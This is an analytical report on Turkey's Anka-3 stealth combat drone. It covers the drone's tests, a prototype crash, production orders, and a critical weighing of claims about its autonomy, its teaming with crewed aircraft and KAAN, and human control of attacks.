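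The public first saw the Anka-3 fly on 3 October 2024, alongside two crewed TUSAŞ trainers at the Teknofest air show in Adana, Daily Sabah reported. Yaylali's *Türkiye's Anka III UCAV demonstrates internal weapons release* reports that the aircraft released a weapon from its internal bay on 9 January 2025 at the Karapınar firing range near Konya. The weapon was a Tolun, released at 20,000 feet and 180 knots, according to TUSAŞ's *ANKA III Achieves Türkiye’s First Internal Weapons Bay Munition Release with TOLUN*.

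Releasing a bomb from an internal bay is harder than dropping one from a wing. When the doors open, air swirls through the bay and can push a light weapon back towards the aircraft. The problem generally gets worse with speed, so a bomb that releases cleanly at 180 knots may not do so at 400. TUSAŞ also reported that the Tolun had struck its target with "millimeter-level precision". Engineers normally measure the accuracy of glide bombs in metres, so the phrase probably means that the bomb hit its target.

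### The loss of a prototype

The programme suffered its first known loss on 25 June 2025, after a second prototype had joined the flight tests. Osborne's *Anka 3 UCAV Prototype Lost In Crash* reported that one of the two aircraft crashed on landing while taking part in Anatolian Eagle, an international exercise at Konya air base. TUSAŞ called it a controlled emergency landing. According to TurDef's *ANKA-III UCAV Performs Controlled Emergency Landing*, the drone came down in an open field at 7:16 pm, nobody was hurt, and TUSAŞ began an investigation.

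These accounts are compatible, since an aircraft can come down under control and still be wrecked. Militarnyi's *Turkey’s Experimental Anka-3 Drone Crashes During Test Flight* describes photographs in which the fuselage is largely intact, the wing is badly damaged and the landing gear seems to have been down. That supports TUSAŞ's claim that the drone was under some control when it reached the ground.

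The cause is less clear. Militarnyi mentions a lost radio link and an engine fault as possible causes. If the Anka-3 has the older Anka's automatic return procedure, it should have landed on a runway after losing only its link. An engine failure fits a field landing better, because a drone without thrust has to land wherever it can glide. The link and the return procedure could also both have failed, as may have happened in the 2012 Anka crash.

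### From 50 aircraft to 80

TUSAŞ prepared for production while it was still replacing the lost aircraft. Yeni Şafak's *TAI to begin mass production of stealth drone Anka III* (2026) reported on 27 January that TUSAŞ had settled the design and would start mass production that year. According to Azman's *TUSAŞ Expects Initial Order for 50+ ANKA-III UCAVs*, Demiroğlu said the company had frozen the production design two months earlier and would build two more prototypes to that design in 2026. TUSAŞ was setting up the production line at the same time and studying the car industry for ways to build quickly and cheaply. Demiroğlu expected the Turkish air force to order more than 50 aircraft.

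That expectation probably did not become a contract in May. GBP's *Türkiye Solidifies Air Power with KAAN, ANKA Serial Production Contracts* (2026) reported that the Defence Industry Agency and TUSAŞ had signed a deal at SAHA for 20 KAAN fighters and more than 50 Anka-3s. But TurDef reported that the deal covered only the fighters, and SETA (2026), a Turkish think tank, calls it the KAAN procurement contract in its list of SAHA contracts. The officials GBP quotes also mention only KAAN. GBP probably combined the signing with the number Demiroğlu had mentioned in January.

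In October, Doğru (2026) reported in *Türk ordusu 80 adet sipariş etti! ANKA-3 için ikinci üretim bandı hazırlanıyor* that the Turkish armed forces had ordered 80 aircraft. This is most likely the order Demiroğlu had been expecting, which would make the total 80. The figure fits "more than 50", and there is little evidence of an earlier contract. If GBP was right about May and the October order was separate, the total would be above 130.

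Doğru also reported that TUSAŞ planned to open a second production line in November for the larger version. Δημητράτος wrote that the company had already finished the new facility. Both articles date from October, so they are not evidence that the line opened on time.

Reported delivery dates differ by a year. Valpolini wrote in May that TUSAŞ planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2028, while Δημητράτος gave 2027. Δημητράτος's report is the more recent and may reflect a faster schedule, but 2027 would leave less than a year between the new version's first flight and its delivery. The Anka-S took about 26 months from first flight to delivery, and the Aksungur about 31. TUSAŞ could still make 2027, since it can reuse what it learned from the first two Anka-3 prototypes and the air force might accept a few early aircraft for its own trials. But 2028 looks more realistic for aircraft that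 squadrons can use, and it could be 2029 if the Anka-3 takes as long as the older drones. On either reported schedule, the Anka-3 was not in service in autumn 2026.

Demiroğlu also spoke of foreign interest in buying the Anka-3 and in developing it jointly. Army Recognition (2026) expects exports to go to customers of the older Anka, who already have a path for training and support. Those customers may not need a stealthy strike aircraft, though. Malaysia, for example, uses its unarmed Ankas to watch ships.

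## How much autonomy Anka-3 has shown

The Anka-3 can fly a set route and land without anyone steering it, much as the older Ankas do. A loyal wingman has to do more. The pilot directing it is busy flying a fighter and gives only short instructions, so the drone has to work out how to follow them. The closest the Anka-3 has publicly come to this role is a set of trials in which TUSAŞ reportedly controlled drones from its Hürjet jet trainer. The Anka-3 has so far appeared with the KAAN fighter only in a simulation.

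### What TUSAŞ claims

TUSAŞ calls its loyal wingman project OKU, from the Turkish for "autonomous wingman". TurDef's *TUSAŞ Prepares Turkish Loyal Wingman* describes a loyal wingman as a drone that carries out missions in support of a pilot and, if necessary, sacrifices itself to save the pilot's aircraft. Army Recognition's *Türkiye validates OKU concept* calls the OKU drones semi-autonomous.

Turkish Aerospace's product page lists crewed-uncrewed teaming among the Anka-3's features. The list doesn't prove that an Anka-3 has done this, because it also includes carrier take-offs, years before the navy expects its carrier.

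An older TUSAŞ specification sheet also lists "Swarm Technologies Combined with AI". In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another, so one person can direct the whole group. The current product page mentions neither swarming nor AI. Army Recognition's *Türkiye unveils autonomous wingman concept linking Kaan fighter with Anka III drones* reports that TUSAŞ said in February 2026 it was still preparing swarm management. The older sheet therefore probably listed a planned feature as an existing one.

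TUSAŞ also said in February that KAAN and the Anka-3 would have working links for communication, guidance and firing before KAAN enters service. TUSAŞ aims to start delivering production KAANs in 2029, which leaves about three years to get those links working.

### Autopilot and formation flights

The autopilot trial of 8 December 2025 was mainly a test of automatic flight, as was the first flight, which TUSAŞ calls fully autonomous. Azman reported in *ANKA-III UCAV Completes Critical Autopilot Flight Test* that the trial took place on the prototype's 46th sortie, as part of a "system identification and verification" campaign.

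In system identification, engineers move the control surfaces in a known way, record how the aircraft responds and correct their mathematical model of it. The autopilot compares the aircraft's heading, height and speed with their target values, then uses the model to calculate how far to move the controls to correct any difference. If the model is wrong, the autopilot can overcorrect, which is especially dangerous in an aircraft without a tail.

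Army Recognition's *Türkiye’s ANKA III Flying Wing Stealth Drone Reaches Critical Milestone* treated the December trial as a key step towards a strike aircraft that needs minimal human intervention. A drone needs a reliable autopilot before it can fly as a wingman, but TUSAŞ had been testing Anka-3's since the third flight, according to TurDef's *Anka-III Performs Third Flight with an Endurance of Two Hours*. The December trial therefore ended a long stretch of basic work.

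Azman also counts two formation flights as tests of autonomy. Haber Aero's *ANKA-3 HÜRJET’e wingmanlık yaptı* reported that in the first, the Anka-3 flew with a Hürjet for 50 minutes at 7,000 feet and 165 knots. Azman dates the flight to 5 May 2024, but Haber Aero reproduces TUSAŞ's post about it from 5 June, so Azman probably has the wrong month. The flight showed that the two aircraft could fly together safely, but not necessarily that the drone was responding to the Hürjet, because the Hürjet's pilot could have kept position beside it while it followed a fixed route.

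Both Anka-3 prototypes took part in the second formation flight, on 19 March 2025. Azman's report does not explain how TUSAŞ kept the two uncrewed aircraft apart. Ground crews could have done it, or engineers could have planned two routes with matching timings. If one drone measured the other's position and followed it, that would be autonomy in keeping formation.

### Control from another aircraft

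The boldest claim about the Anka-3 dates from 30 October 2024. Army Recognition's *Turkish TAI’s ANKA-3 Becomes First Next-Gen Stealth Combat Drone* reported that it had become "the first drone in history to be controlled by another aircraft". The article relied on a post on X by the account SİYAH SANCAK and does not identify the controlling aircraft, the commands its crew gave or the length of the trial. *Big Ideas Small Progress*, in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, repeated the story with the caveat "If claims are to be believed" and traced it to the same post, so it adds no independent support. Azman's list of the programme's milestones includes a bomb test on 22 October 2024 but no trial of airborne control that month.

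The claim to be first in history is wrong in any case, because in 1944 US Navy crews in Avenger bombers used radio and television to steer TDR-1 attack drones into Japanese targets. More recently, crews of the US Army's AH-64E Apache helicopters have controlled the flight and sensors of Gray Eagle drones. The article's headline makes a narrower claim, that the Anka-3 was the first "next-gen stealth combat drone" that a crew operated fully from an aircraft. That is harder to disprove because few such drones exist, but it still rests on the X post.

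There is better evidence that some kind of airborne control took place. Osborne's *Turkish Uncrewed Wingman Concepts Take Flight* reports that TUSAŞ has demonstrated control of drones from a Hürjet in trials involving the Anka-3. This may be the event the X account announced. The Hürjet is a plausible choice because it has two seats, so one person can fly while the other manages the drone.

A NATO standard divides control of a drone into five levels. At the first two, the crew only receives the drone's data, either through another station or directly. At the third, the crew also operates its sensors, and at the fourth it also directs its flight. The fifth adds take-off and landing. The Apache crews work at the fourth level. The October 2024 claim, if true, implies at least that level for the Anka-3.

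Even the fifth level would not require any autonomy, because the crew could do by radio everything a ground crew normally does. Army Recognition presents this as an advantage, writing that the Anka-3 can work with another aircraft with less AI than American and Chinese drones need. But a lone fighter pilot can't fly one aircraft and steer another for long, so a drone paired with the single-seat KAAN would have to handle most of its own flying.

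### KAAN on a screen

At the World Defense Show in Riyadh in February 2026, TUSAŞ used LED screens to show how a KAAN pilot might act as mission commander for two Anka-3s. The presentation showed the three aircraft leaving a hangar, flying in formation and carrying out an attack. The AI functions TUSAŞ also announced were for the exhibit itself, which it planned to take to Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

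Three months later, Army Recognition's *Türkiye presents Anka-3 stealth drone carrying Süper Şimşek Strike UAVs* reported that TUSAŞ had "demonstrated the Kaan operating alongside two Anka-3s". It did not mention the screens, so a reader could easily think the three aircraft had flown together. At the time of the Riyadh show, KAAN had flown only twice, both times in 2024, and TUSAŞ had since reserved that prototype for ground tests.

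Some of the equipment for real flights exists or is in development. Army Recognition's *Türkiye’s Aselsan links KAAN stealth fighter with ANKA-3 and KIZILELMA drones* describes an Aselsan data link meant to connect the fighter to both drones and to be hard for an enemy to detect. Azman expects OKU to reach KAAN "at later stages", which is vaguer than TUSAŞ's promise of links before KAAN enters service. In July 2026, the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber still described the Anka-3 joining KAAN or the Eurofighter as a possibility in *Türk SİHA’ları ortak mimaride de başrolde olacak*.

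Baykar has published a much clearer test of its jet drone, the Kızılelma, which is also a candidate to fly with KAAN. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s ‘Fighter Drone’ Teamed With M-346 Fighter-Trainer In Autonomy Trials*, reported that in May 2026 the drone took off from Çorlu and joined an M-346, a two-seat jet from the Italian company Leonardo. The M-346's crew then took control and ordered changes of position, separations and rejoins, which the Kızılelma carried out by itself. Yaylali (2025), in *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup*, reported that it had also hit an aerial target beyond visual range in November 2025. The account of the M-346 trials comes from the two manufacturers, but it identifies the aircraft, the place and what the crew and drone each did, and an Italian Air Force jet flew alongside. On the public evidence, the Kızılelma is therefore ahead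 of the Anka-3 as a loyal wingman. Newdick cautions that the trials leave unclear how much decision-making the drone can handle, and that swarming would be harder still.

### Launching the Süper Şimşek

The Anka-3 may also direct smaller drones. The Süper Şimşek is about 4 m long, weighs up to 200 kg and can carry 35 to 50 kg of jamming equipment, decoys or explosives. An Anka-3 first released one on 8 April 2025. According to Turkish Aerospace's *SÜPER ŞİMŞEK COMPLETES AUTONOMOUS FLIGHT AFTER RELEASE FROM ANKA III*, the Süper Şimşek separated "under pilot command", flew autonomously for 50 minutes and landed by parachute.

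Other accounts make the test sound more warlike or more autonomous. *Türkiye’s homegrown drone “Anka III” completes firing test (China)*, a Chinese report carried by the Turkish government's Directorate of Communications, called it a live-fire test of an explosive drone, but the drone came down by parachute and did not attack anything. Army Recognition later wrote of small drones "capable of autonomous release". TUSAŞ's account is more reliable on this point because the company ran the test and had little reason to understate its drone's autonomy.

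In May 2026 TUSAŞ displayed an Anka-3 on the ground with two Süper Şimşeks under its wings, and in August it published pictures of an Anka-3 flying with two. The pictures show that the aircraft can carry the pair, but they do not show it releasing both or the three drones working as a team. So the public record consists of release testing in 2025 and carriage testing with two Süper Şimşeks in 2026.

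### A strike on a radar

TUSAŞ has in mind using this combination to attack air-defence radars, among other missions. Army Recognition describes a plan in which the Anka-3 stays outside the defending missiles' range and sends Süper Şimşeks ahead. The small drones could provoke the enemy into switching on the radar, then jam it or dive into it.

The Anka-3 can search for the radar with a receiver that measures the direction of the signal, but an error of one degree at a distance of 100 km puts the estimated position 1.7 km to one side. The aircraft can narrow down the position by taking bearings from several places, provided the radar keeps transmitting and does not move. A person or a computer then has to decide whether the signal comes from the intended target or from a decoy, a civilian radar or an ally.

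The table divides such a strike into steps.

| Step | Reported tests | Claims and plans | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | automatic flight since December 2023 | – | people on the ground order the mission |
| Navigation | autopilot trials and two formation flights | flight without GPS | people plan the route; later, KAAN's pilot could change it |
| Search | camera on a test range | receivers for radar signals; Süper Şimşeks that provoke the radar | unclear |
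| Identification | none of a radar | Süper Şimşek finds targets itself | unclear |
| Choice of target | another Anka marked the target in March 2025 | KAAN's pilot supervises targeting | presumably a ground crew in 2025; later, KAAN's pilot |
| Weapon release | several bombs and one Süper Şimşek | firing link from KAAN | a pilot, in the Süper Şimşek test |
| Return | automatic landing | automatic return after a lost link, if the Anka-3 has the older drones' system | engineers set the procedure in advance |

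The March 2025 test is the closest TUSAŞ has come to a strike by several drones. Turkish Aerospace's *ANKA III ADDS ANOTHER CAPABILITY WITH SUCCESSFUL LGK-82 MUNITION TEST* reports that another airborne Anka designated the target while the Anka-3 released a guided bomb from 10 km away. This was useful because the stealthy Anka-3 did not have to point its own laser at the target. But an operator on the ground normally aims the older Anka's laser, so the drones probably linked two human crews rather than making decisions together.

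The reported tests thus cover the beginning and end of the mission much better than the middle, which involves finding, identifying and choosing a target. Autonomy would matter most in these steps, both for the pilot's workload and for anyone near the target.

### Who approves an attack

TUSAŞ's phrase "under pilot command" is its clearest statement about human control of a release. The pilot was presumably on the ground, since TUSAŞ does not mention a controlling aircraft. But the phrase describes one test and does not commit the company to the same rule in combat.

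A person might order the release of a Süper Şimşek without choosing its target. Azman describes the drone as a cruise missile with a range of 900 km for use against fixed targets, so a person would choose the target before launch. The Chinese report, citing TUSAŞ, describes a drone that locates targets autonomously. A person might then approve only the launch, and the drone, which can fly for about 80 minutes, might choose what to hit an hour later. Both descriptions could be accurate if TUSAŞ offers different sensors and software for different missions.

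The plans for KAAN are also unclear about how much control the pilot would have over the drones. Army Recognition writes that the pilot would supervise targeting and engagement. This could mean that the pilot approves every shot, or that the drones attack unless the pilot stops them. The second arrangement gives a busy pilot much less control. For the Kızılelma trials, Baykar and Leonardo went further, saying that human pilots would keep full control and decision-making at all times.

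In December 2023 Türkiye was one of 11 states that abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four. The resolution mainly expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so the abstention does not show whether Türkiye accepts a rule that a person must approve each attack.

### Arguments for and against more autonomy

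The simplest argument for the Anka-3 is that it carries no pilot who could be killed or captured. Army Recognition makes this argument for strikes deep inside well-defended areas, where radars and missiles put crewed aircraft at most risk. This benefit does not depend on autonomy, since a remotely controlled drone also keeps its crew out of danger.

Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy. Army Recognition's *Türkiye Advances Stealth Combat Drone Capability* places the Anka-3 among aircraft expected to operate without GPS, and links this to its speed. But speed alone can't establish an aircraft's position, so without GPS the Anka-3 would need another method, such as measuring its own movements precisely or comparing the ground below with stored images.

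Controlling Anka-3 from a nearby fighter would help protect the command link from jamming. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a command sent from 50 km away arrives 25 times as strong as one from a similar transmitter 250 km away. A jammer would need 25 times the power to drown it out. This is a good reason to team Anka-3 with KAAN, although the fighter and its pilot would have to fly closer to the danger.

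If the link fails anyway, the drone can either abandon the mission and return home or continue without human judgment. Army Recognition says American designers want their drones to continue independently, whereas the Anka-3 relies more on control from another aircraft. FORCE acknowledges ethical questions about how much autonomy a drone of this class should have, but considers it more urgent to prove that one can work with a crewed fighter at all. This becomes a problem if the proven system enters combat before anyone has settled what it may do alone, because operators who have lost the link cannot call off an attack, even if civilians have arrived at the target.

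Newdick's doubts about how far the Kızılelma's AI has developed apply even more to the Anka-3, for which TUSAŞ has published less. Even if the Anka-3 had run target-identification software on all 46 of its sorties up to December 2025 without a mistake, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an error rate above about 6%, or one sortie in 16. Baykar and Leonardo used simulations before their trials in May. Simulations can add thousands of runs cheaply, but they are less good at revealing how the software will behave when an enemy does something the programmers did not expect.
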